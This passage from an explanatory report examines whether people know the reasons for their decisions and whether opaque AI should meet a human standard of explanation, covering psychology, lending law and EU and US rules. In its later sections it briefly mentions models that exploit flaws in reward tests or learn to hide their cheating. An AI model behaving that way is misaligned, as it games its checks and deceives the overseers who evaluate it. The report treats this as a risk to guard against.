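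Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) questioned whether the students had run out of reasons. They found that many people did not believe the story's assurances that nobody would be harmed. Someone who thinks incest is likely to damage a family has a reason to condemn it, even if an interviewer insists this case is an exception. Others thought that violating a moral norm was itself wrong, which is also a reason. Once the researchers took these beliefs into account, very few people still seemed dumbfounded.

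Dumbfounding is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared that people don't know their own reasons. Some of the students may have known their reasons but failed to defend them in an argument. The survey experiment is harder to dismiss, because the participants defended a view they had just rejected.

### When people know what they weighed

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provided much better evidence that people can explain their choices. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the real weights by fitting mathematical models to each person's choices. Earlier studies had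 generally assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes, but these models allowed for people who took shortcuts, such as considering only the most important one.

The average correlation between the weights a person reported giving to each attribute and the weights they actually used was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made their decisions easy to describe. Excluding these people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified their method correctly, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

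Morris and colleagues then applied the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. Each observer saw every choice one person had made and tried to work out that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The people who had made the choices received no such bonus but were still more accurate, with average correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This result surprised specialists. When the researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or more.

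The advantage over observers suggests introspection but does not prove it. People may instead have relied on memories of earlier choices of homes, or on knowing that they hate small rooms. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate. Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate.

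The conditions also favoured accurate answers, because the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and every attribute appeared in a table. They asked about considerations that participants could see, while Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that people would not think to list. Both sets of results can be correct, because a person might know how much they valued a large kitchen without knowing that they tended to prefer whichever home they saw last.

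Attention may explain part of the difference between the studies. In one experiment, many people concentrating on another task fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, proposes that people overlook some of their own mental processes in the same way and could notice them by paying attention. For example, someone estimating how common murder is may rely on how easily examples come to mind, and might learn to notice this. So far the evidence is mostly indirect, much of it from therapies that train patients to notice automatic thoughts.

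### Experts

Training helps people describe their decisions, though perhaps not by improving their introspection. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies of clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from test scores and stockbrokers assessing shares. Researchers compared how much weight the experts said they gave each indicator with how much it actually affected their judgements. They found serious discrepancies, but almost every study found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the experts were reciting rules they had learned in training. If so, a stockbroker could describe a colleague's decisions about as well as their own.

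Much of an expert's skill does not come from rules like these. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. They recognised a familiar type of situation, which brought an action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out to check that it would work. Klein described a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and he began to feel that something was wrong. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in a basement that he did not know existed.

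The lieutenant credited a sixth sense. Klein's questions brought out a better explanation, that the living room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. The floor had muffled the noise of the basement fire. On this account, the lieutenant had responded to real evidence that he could not at first name. But he knew about the basement by the time of the interview, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect anyone who knew about it to find the heat and the quiet plausible causes. The explanation makes sense of the decision, but the interview alone cannot establish that those signs prompted it.

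Judges have to give reasons, yet they can reach very different decisions from the same facts. Kevin Clancy and colleagues (1981) gave 208 US federal judges the same 16 hypothetical cases, and the judges all agreed to impose a prison sentence in only three. In one case the average prison term was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15. Judges may openly disagree about what punishment is for, so these differences don't necessarily mean that any of them misreported their reasons. But if a colleague would have given a much shorter sentence on the same grounds, citing the seriousness of the crime doesn't fully explain the longer one.

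The most famous claim about hidden influences on judges is that meal breaks affect their rulings. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The share of favourable rulings started at about 65 per cent, fell almost to zero by the end of a session, and returned to about 65 per cent after a meal break. If hunger or fatigue caused this, a judge would be very unlikely to cite either as a reason.

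However, cases did not come up in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners were much less likely to get parole, so the parole rate would have fallen even if the judges had never got hungry. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they took legal representation into account.

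Andreas Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that timing could account for much of the remaining drop. Favourable rulings took longer on average, so if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break, the last cases in a session would mostly be refusals. These criticisms make the study poor evidence for a large effect of hunger. The study also didn't record how judges explained their decisions, so even if hunger did affect their rulings, it couldn't show whether they had noticed.

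### Overrating how well we understand other people

People also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Emma Young, 2022) describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Participants read about a human expert or an algorithm assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, looking for disease in an MRI scan or choosing whom to hire from video interviews. They said they understood the human's decision process better than the algorithm's.

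Other participants first had to explain how the person or the algorithm would make the decision, which tends to expose gaps in people's knowledge. Ratings of understanding fell for both, but further for the human, and in some cases the difference disappeared. In a later experiment, thinking about how they differed from a radiologist made participants less confident that they understood the radiologist, but did not lower their ratings of an algorithm. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that people assume an expert thinks as they do, but assume this less readily of software.

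The experiments measured how well people felt they understood experts and algorithms, but did not test how well they could predict the decisions of either. The results therefore show that people's confidence in their understanding of experts is fragile, but they do not show that experts and algorithms are equally hard to understand.

### Which decisions people explain well

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about a cause when it is easy to recall, seems plausible and has few plausible rivals. Someone who has just been punched by a stranger will correctly explain why they dislike the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson also expected reasonable accuracy from university admissions officers and car mechanics, because they work under clear rules about what should count and get feedback when they depart from them. People also know things about themselves that outsiders don't, such as what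 they were trying to achieve. The rental study suggests that people can also report how much weight they gave to explicit considerations, at least when they were paying attention and are asked soon after deciding.

People are likely to explain a decision badly when the thing that influenced it seems too trivial or improper to count as a reason. Examples include the order of the options, a contrast with the previous case and another person's tone of voice. People may also overlook the effect of something that didn't happen, as when they dislike someone because that person never did anything friendly. Explanations probably get worse with time, because people forget details and fill the gaps with the usual reasons for such decisions.

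A loan officer who has just refused an application may be able to say fairly accurately whether the late payments or the low income mattered more. The officer's denial that the applicant's accent made any difference is much less reliable, even if sincere. To test the denial, the bank would have to compare the officer's decisions about many similar applicants with different accents.

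## Does human opacity excuse opaque machines?

A loan officer can sincerely deny that an applicant's accent affected a decision and still be wrong, yet banks continue to employ loan officers. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to reject an AI system for similar opacity. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) give an influential version of this double-standard argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*.

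Zerilli and colleagues think people should have a right to an explanation when software makes a decision about them, and they object only to the kind of explanation that some regulators want. They criticise a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which considered it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. It also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if those systems were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues reply that the people who now make these decisions cannot meet the committee's standard either. Applying it only to machines could keep AI out of the fields that have most to gain from it.

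### Reasons without mechanisms

Their case starts from how people justify their actions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry, the design stance describes how the parts of a thing work together, and the intentional stance refers to beliefs and goals. In an example from Zerilli and colleagues, Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving to buy a home. A record of everything her neurons did that evening would be far longer and wouldn't help a friend who wanted to know why she hadn't come out.

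Zerilli and colleagues argue that official decisions are explained at the same level. A judge explains a sentence by citing the facts and the law, and Zerilli and colleagues know of no case where a judge had to describe the brain processes behind it. Such explanations deliberately leave out most causes. Someone refused by a bank usually wants to know why it refused instead of approving, and expects to hear the one or two factors that mattered most. Banks and courts use AI for the same practical decisions, so they think people are owed the same sort of explanation when AI is used, and that extra technical detail may only get in the way.

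Zerilli and colleagues borrow examples from earlier research on car insurance. An insurer could list the factors that raised or lowered a driver's predicted risk, such as the number of trips at night. It could give the share of similar drivers who qualified for the cheapest rate, or describe a similar customer who later had an accident. Or it could tell the driver that they would have qualified for that rate if they had done no more than 10 per cent of their driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues know that these explanations simplify what the software computes, but they think talk of beliefs and goals also simplifies what goes on in a brain, and people still find it useful.

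They support their view of people with legal practice as well as psychology. Higher courts review a judge's use of discretion only within narrow limits and are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's assessment of whether a witness was believable. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it. Even a careful written judgment may therefore not reveal what decided the case.

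Buckner (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from comparative psychology, where researchers have often tested animals unfairly against people. In some experiments, children sat in a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas. Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ones. He thinks critics of neural networks make this mistake when they assume that people who give reasons for an action are reporting its causes.

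Buckner also separates explaining what caused a decision from justifying it, and he notes that DARPA wanted AI systems to answer both kinds of question. "How do I correct an error?" calls for causes, while "When can I trust you?" calls for a justification, and one method may not be able to supply both. He describes a system that justified a network's moves in the video game *Frogger* with reasons collected from human players. People found these reasons more satisfying than more accurate accounts, although the reasons had no direct link to what caused the moves. According to Buckner, people's own justifications are often no better connected to their actions. But he asks only for a fair comparison, and he allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of AI than of people.

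In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) rely on justification alone. They distinguish explaining a decision, which requires identifying the reasons that moved the decision-maker, from justifying it, which only requires showing that there are good reasons for it. They think post hoc tools cannot identify what moved the decision-maker, but they conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* similarly argues that the quality of the reasons matters, not whether they match anybody's motives.

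This view suits some decisions better than others. If software finds a tumour on a scan, a doctor can check the finding with a biopsy without knowing what led the software to it. But a bank could refuse a woman a loan because of her sex and then cite her debts, which might be a sound reason to refuse anyone. She would still have a complaint if the bank would have approved a man with the same debts, and nobody can establish that without asking what caused the refusal.

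Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues in three steps:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If that is so, people who want opaque AI to be more transparent are mistaken.
3. Therefore, they are mistaken.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and critics have attacked both.

### Are machines at least as transparent as people?

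The evidence for this premise is weaker than it may have looked in 2018. People choosing between homes later reported their priorities quite accurately, while SHAP often did little better than chance at predicting how changing one input would alter a network's output. The tests measured different things, so their results are not directly comparable, and Peters wrote in 2022 that he knew of no study comparing the two kinds of explanation. But nobody can assume that a list of factors generated for a network is as reliable as one that a person gives.

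Peters's main objection is that a person's stated reasons also affect what the person does next. Suppose a recruiter rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then decides another case as if experience didn't matter. Colleagues will complain that the recruiter is inconsistent. Most people try to avoid such complaints, so a reason that was false when they gave it can become one they act on. Philosophers call this "mindshaping".

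Some of the evidence comes from the same choice-blindness experiments that others cite to show that people are opaque. When participants later chose between the same two faces again, they kept picking the face that the researchers had tricked them into defending. In a similar study of political opinions, the changed attitudes persisted a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

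Peters describes software that predicts reoffending from a person's ethnicity, while a separate explanation tool attributes the prediction to age. The tool cannot alter the software, so the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices. By contrast, a person who cited age as their reason would be under some pressure to start basing their predictions on age.

The pressure to live up to stated reasons helps later applicants more than the one who asked for an explanation. Participants in the photograph experiment later acted in line with reasons that could not explain their original choice. Similarly, an officer who marks down an applicant for an accent but blames late payments may become stricter about everyone's late payments and still mark down accents. Peters notes that people are seldom accused of inconsistency and infers that they mostly live up to their stated reasons. But colleagues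 can complain only about inconsistencies they see, and few will have read all of an officer's files. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of machines, and he expects this mostly in fields such as medicine and law, where other people check the reasons.

Peters also argues that opaque human judgements can have a transparent origin. A medical student learns the reasons for a rule, then applies the rule until it becomes a habit. Years later, the doctor may have forgotten those reasons and be unable to explain a judgement that still rests on them. A neural network, by contrast, can learn from correlations in data without anyone having examined the reasons behind them. Peters concedes that people can also absorb prejudices from their training and surroundings, so his argument supports an expert's intuition only if the profession's norms were sound to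 begin with.

### Holding a language model to its reasons

Peters was writing about tools such as LIME, which are separate from the model that makes the decision. A language model can write both the reasons and the decision, and reasons it writes first can influence the decision. But giving a reason does not change the model's weights, so when the next applicant's file arrives in a new conversation, the earlier reason has no effect unless the bank supplies it again.

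A bank could do this by keeping a register of the reasons its model has given, including the relevant ones with each new file, and sending any decision that conflicts with them to a person. It could also use the reasons in training. If the model attributes a refusal to three late payments, software can remove those payments from the file and run the model again. Training could then reward the model when its decision changes in the way its stated reason implies. This reward would depend on the model's decisions, unlike a penalty on written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its cheating rather than stop. However, it would cover only the facts that somebody thought to change, so a model could pass every test about late payments and still respond to applicants' names.

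Peters's contrast therefore applies more to AI that nobody holds to its explanations than to AI in general. People learn to be consistent from their upbringing and are pressed to be so by colleagues, while a bank would have to build that pressure into the system around a model. There seems to be little direct evidence yet of how well that would work.

*Explainability Through Systematicity* adds that the justifications for an AI's outputs must fit together as well as being good individually. Otherwise, people might face "an endlessly inventive AI" that produces new principles whenever someone dislikes the old ones. This worry is realistic for language models, which sometimes contradict themselves from one question to the next. Someone who reads one explanation at a time will not notice these contradictions, so the bank would have to compare reasons across many applicants.

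### The people around the decision-maker

Human decision-makers rarely work alone. Peters describes the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's reply that institutions can make up for the limits of individual minds through judicial norms and other social checks. A supervisor, a complaints department and eventually a court may review an officer's refusal, and each can demand better reasons. Psychological experiments on individuals don't include these checks.

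Zerilli and colleagues doubt that such checks are as good as they sound. They cite research suggesting that prejudicial news coverage affects judges about as much as juries. They also point out that groups may insist on a justification without examining it. In a 1978 study, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person gave a reason, even if it was only that they had to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues admit that a photocopier queue is very different from a public committee. Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, makes a related complaint about Dariusz Jemielniak's argument that AI erodes the rationality of organisations. She thinks he compares AI with a more idealised picture of human judgement than the evidence supports.

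The better defence of opaque machines is that it is unfair to compare a committee with one machine, because a committee is also more transparent than one person. A bank could have the same supervisors and complaints department oversee an AI system. This is a fair point, although many of these checks depend on questioning the decision-maker. A supervisor can ask a bank officer what "unreliable applicant" meant and notice if the story changes, but would need another way to question a neural network.

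### Running the decision again

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms have more potential for transparency than people in cases of discrimination. Only months earlier, Zerilli and colleagues had written that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms had the greater potential.

They accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, but an investigator can run it. If a bank's model refuses a woman, the investigator can change her recorded sex, leave everything else alone and see whether the decision changes. A loan officer cannot forget the first application and decide afresh. When asked for the reason, the officer may lie or not know it.

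Investigators can also study how people built the model. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", the algorithm that produces the screener from data. People choose what the trainer should predict, which examples it learns from and which facts about applicants it can use. Suppose a model recommends few women for sales jobs. Investigators can check whether the screener uses sex directly, whether the company chose a measure of success that disadvantages women, whether the model lacks some relevant fact, or whether the gap reflects unequal opportunities earlier in life. If a manager had chosen the staff, investigators would have to infer from the results what the manager was looking for.

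None of this is possible without records and access. An applicant, for example, cannot rerun the bank's model. Kleinberg and colleagues want rules that make companies store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make them available for examination. They warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

The test has gaps. Changing an applicant's recorded sex does nothing if the model infers sex from their job or purchases. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so an investigator has to run each version many times and compare how often the model refuses.

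Kleinberg and colleagues also overstate the contrast when they call experiments of this kind impossible with people. Nisbett and Bellows gave participants different versions of the same job application file, which showed how each fact affected the group's judgments. A bank could test its officers the same way to find out whether they were biased as a group, but the results could seldom explain one officer's decision about one applicant. With a model, the bank can test the particular decision an applicant is complaining about.

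This ability is a reason to use algorithms, as defenders of the double-standard argument would like, but it is also a reason not to settle for the kind of explanation a person would give. A bank that can easily check whether sex affected a refusal has little excuse for not checking.

### Is equal transparency enough?

Hill argues that even if AI can give reasons as good as people's, the hidden processes behind its decisions differ from those behind human ones. The human processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, and people have long experience of the decisions they produce. Those in AI systems change fast and vary with each system's data, design and goals. Reasons that sound human may therefore reassure people when they ought to be alarmed.

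Hill's extreme example is an AI system that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, a danger he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argues that however opaque people are, nothing in their hidden processes would lead them to do that. He also worries about more ordinary harms. Human racism takes fairly predictable forms, but AI might discriminate in new ways and hide it better, so pointing out that people are racist too does not answer his concern. Hill denies applying a double standard, saying he would not entrust decisions to people either if they changed as quickly and varied as much as AI systems do.

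Research on language models supports his claim about variety. In Young's tests, some models acknowledged planted hints more than twice as often as others. A bank that switches to a newer model cannot assume that the old results still apply, whereas psychologists' decades-old findings are still a reasonable guide to what today's loan officers will overlook. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that people can use their knowledge of social norms to understand a human decision, even if the person who made it cannot give the reasons.

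But people can share an understanding that is wrong. The participants and observers in Nisbett and Bellows's study often made the same mistakes about what had influenced a judgement. Human decisions also vary more than Hill's description suggests. The US judges, for example, gave very different sentences in the same hypothetical cases.

Buckner questions whether networks are as alien as they seem. He describes an experiment in which people looked at apparently meaningless images and, choosing from a fixed list, guessed with high accuracy which label a network had given each one. People can ordinarily say that an image looks like nothing in particular, but the network could not.

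Hill's argument survives these objections because it depends only on a difference of degree. It gives people good reason to want more evidence about AI before they rely on it, but that evidence may not have to be an explanation. Long testing and close monitoring might also show that a system's hidden processes are safe, and a plausible post hoc explanation could conceal the danger that worries Hill.

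### When reasons are not enough

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two situations. One arises when only a system's design can explain what went wrong. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned. An engineer trying to prevent another crash needs to know about that sensor. It would not help to explain the crash in terms of beliefs and goals, by saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to push its nose down, because many different designs could have produced the same false "belief".

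Human behaviour occasionally calls for the same kind of explanation. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than a desire to insult people does. But scientists can rarely explain a person's decisions by brain wiring, while engineers can often inspect the design of their software. Because engineers can also change that design, Günther and Kasirzadeh hold people more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for other people's. They argue that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, and more transparency is often feasible for software than for people.

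Defenders could answer that crash investigators and passengers' families need different explanations, and that reasons may still be the best explanation for most people affected by a decision. This seems right, but it means that Zerilli and colleagues' preference for reasons over accounts of a system's "architectural innards" cannot hold for everyone who has to judge the system.

The other situation arises when no description in terms of beliefs and goals fits the system at all. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a "proper black box". They rely on Dennett's condition that the description must help to predict what the system will do. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 inputs, each giving the colour of a pixel. One of the quantities that decides the answer might be:

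x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Nobody knows how to turn this into a belief about dogs, such as that they have four legs. Explanations of the kind that work for car insurance fail here. A viewer learns nothing from hearing that this quantity counted towards "dog". The network might have detected a dog if one pixel had been blue, but knowing that does not help anyone predict its answer for the next picture. A post hoc tool might translate the quantity into something readable, but nobody could verify the translation. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only explanations of the design are left.

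The problem is less serious for a model that assesses loans from a table of facts, because late payments and income already mean something to the applicant. It may also be less common than it seemed in 2021, since Cammarata's work suggests that most neurons in one language model have one main function. Where the problem occurs, an explanation of the design may consist mostly of arithmetic, which is no use to a person whose application was rejected. In that case, it may be better not to use the network for decisions that need reasons.

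### One flaw in every copy

A hidden flaw in one loan officer affects only that officer's applicants, and they can try another bank. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model and data, the chance is one in ten.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that some human decisions reach just as far. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and a leader can send an army to war. In their view, the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. Parole decisions and medical screening call for certification and regular monitoring, such as independent reviews and published reasons. For ranking web pages, certification may be enough. This answers the charge that they ignore scale, but it also concedes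 much to their critics, because a model that assesses millions of applicants would have to meet a stricter standard than any single loan officer.

Copying also has an advantage. Once somebody finds a flaw, the developer can correct every copy, whereas an employer has to retrain officers one at a time. Zerilli and colleagues think prejudice is especially hard to remove from people because it is often tied to emotion and survives contrary evidence. They think many biases in AI are easier to correct, for example by adding more varied faces to a face recognition system's training data. But developers can correct only the flaws that somebody has found, and the more copies there are, the more it is worth spending to look for them.

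Critics also point out that an officer who errs can lose their job or go to prison, which gives people a reason to behave that software lacks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray, while machines "cannot be incentivised to behave poorly". This reply is much less convincing now that developers train models by rewarding results, and some models have learned to earn the reward by exploiting flaws in the test.

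Buckner observes that people do the same. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* have spent 12 hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points. He says the remedy is to change the game's rewards, not to accuse the players of irrationality. That is sensible, but the designer first has to learn what the players are doing, and could not learn it from their scores alone.

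Zerilli and colleagues accept one ground for a double standard. If AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, they think regulators would probably be right to hold it to a higher standard, since those improvements are the main reason to use it. Research by Kleinberg and colleagues on New York courts found that an algorithm could in principle allow judges to jail 42 per cent fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. A transparency rule that kept such a system out of use would harm the defendants who stayed in jail as a result. A court would still need evidence that the system achieved this reduction in practice.

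### What people can still ask for

The double-standard argument succeeds against anyone who demands a complete causal account of every decision, because people cannot give one and a loan applicant could do little with one. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) suggests that requiring full transparency before trusting AI in science may be too demanding, since scientists' conclusions from evidence can always turn out to be wrong, even without AI.

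Many supporters of explainable AI never wanted a complete account. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments about medical AI, including the point that an explanation "does not require knowing the flow of bits". It also includes a comparison of explanation methods to the ideal gas law, an idealisation that still helps people to understand real gases. The comparison is a good defence of simplification, but physicists know that the law becomes unreliable at high pressures and low temperatures, while people who use standard methods such as LIME or SHAP seldom know when an explanation has become unreliable.

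The argument has much less force against narrower demands. An applicant can ask whether her sex affected the decision, and the bank can check by rerunning her file with that entry changed. An auditor can ask whether the bank gives the same reasons for similar refusals, and an engineer can ask whether one faulty sensor could bring down a plane. Nobody has to follow every step of a computation to answer these questions. The answers are useful even though it may be impossible to get equally good ones about a person.

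The argument also doesn't establish that banks and courts ask enough of people now. Its benchmark for machines is the standard that human decision-makers currently meet, which might be too low. A bank that tests its model with altered applications could also give some to its loan officers without telling them.

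## What do law, lending and medicine require in place of full understanding?

A hospital cannot see why a surgeon decided to operate, so it relies on other evidence. The surgeon passed examinations and worked under supervision before getting a licence. They keep notes, which colleagues can read if something goes wrong. The patient can ask for reasons, get a second opinion or complain to a regulator that can withdraw the licence. Banks and courts have similar arrangements for loan officers and judges. These safeguards make bad decisions easier to find and reverse, even though they don't reveal what anyone was thinking.

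Records and appeals work at least as well with machines as with people. A bank that keeps the model and the applicant's file can rerun the decision years later, and it can let the applicant appeal to a person. Supervision is less dependable, because it requires a supervisor who can tell the system's good advice from its bad.

Licensing is the hardest to transfer to AI systems. A medical examination asks a few hundred questions, and examiners infer that anyone who answers them well can also handle many situations the questions left out, because they have long experience of what people who pass go on to do. A doctor who can recognise pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays can nearly always recognise it on another's, but a network with the same marks might not. Approving an AI system therefore takes more testing than licensing a person, or else some evidence of how the system gets its answers.

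### Europe's right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a company needs the decision for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In both cases the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system.

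In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which would not explain it adequately. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

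The company had a commercial reason for secrecy, like the bank that considers its income threshold proprietary. The court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny the customer access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution*, points out that the words "based solely on" limit the right under Article 22. A bank might avoid the article by having an officer approve each of the network's refusals. The court had already made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. But nobody has fixed how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies, and it probably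 doesn't cover cases that an officer really reconsiders.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 14 cannot guarantee that they will catch the system's mistakes, as the experiment with hospital clinicians and biased AI showed.

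Article 86 gives anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision the right to ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right would cover an applicant whose loan officer followed the network's advice.

Most of this has yet to take effect. The rules were due to apply to high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act days earlier. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and covers credit assessment. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, a category that includes many medical devices under the original Act.

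These dates govern Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose original start date was 2 August 2026, so an applicant might try to use it now. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and a bank could reply that the rules defining those systems do not apply yet. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

### America's duty to give reasons

US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, whether a person or a machine decides. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B under it, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* generally gives a lender 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too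 low.

The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If a scoring system refused someone because of the age of their car, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. When a loan officer decides, the reasons must relate to the facts the officer actually reviewed. The rule holds people and machines to much the same standard, although a bank can more easily check the reasons given for a machine's decision.

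The reasons can still explain very little. Lenders don't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the comments, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

Nor do the comments prescribe one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The choice can change the answer. Take the applicant from the start of this report, who scored 2.6 when the bank required 3, and suppose the averages are as follows:

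| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5.6 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Late payments | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Credit cards | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.0 |

Compared with the average for people who just passed, the applicant lost most on late payments (0.8 points) and did better on income. Compared with the average for all applicants, they lost most on income (1.4 points) and least on late payments (0.2). The bank could therefore give either late payments or income as the main reason, and either answer would follow a method the regulator accepts. SHAP scores depend on the choice of average in the same way. With a neural network, the bank also has to estimate how much each factor contributed, so it may get the reasons wrong even after choosing a method.

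The CFPB once told lenders not to tick reasons on its sample forms unless those reasons were specific and accurate (CFPB circular, 2023). Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) gives the example of a lender that lowers someone's credit limit because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" would be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods. Morrison Foerster's *CFPB Issues Guidance on AI Use in Credit Decisions* reports the bureau's view that lenders could not use a black box if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons.

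The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular and a similar one from 2022 as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed an official interpretation, but the regulation and its comments still require lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit. A lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone therefore still has no obvious way to comply.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of them to refusal notices. The most important for AI removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed one group, even unintentionally. If a network disadvantages women by relying on facts that correlate with sex, a notice listing those facts might be accurate, but the applicant would have no way of seeing the pattern.

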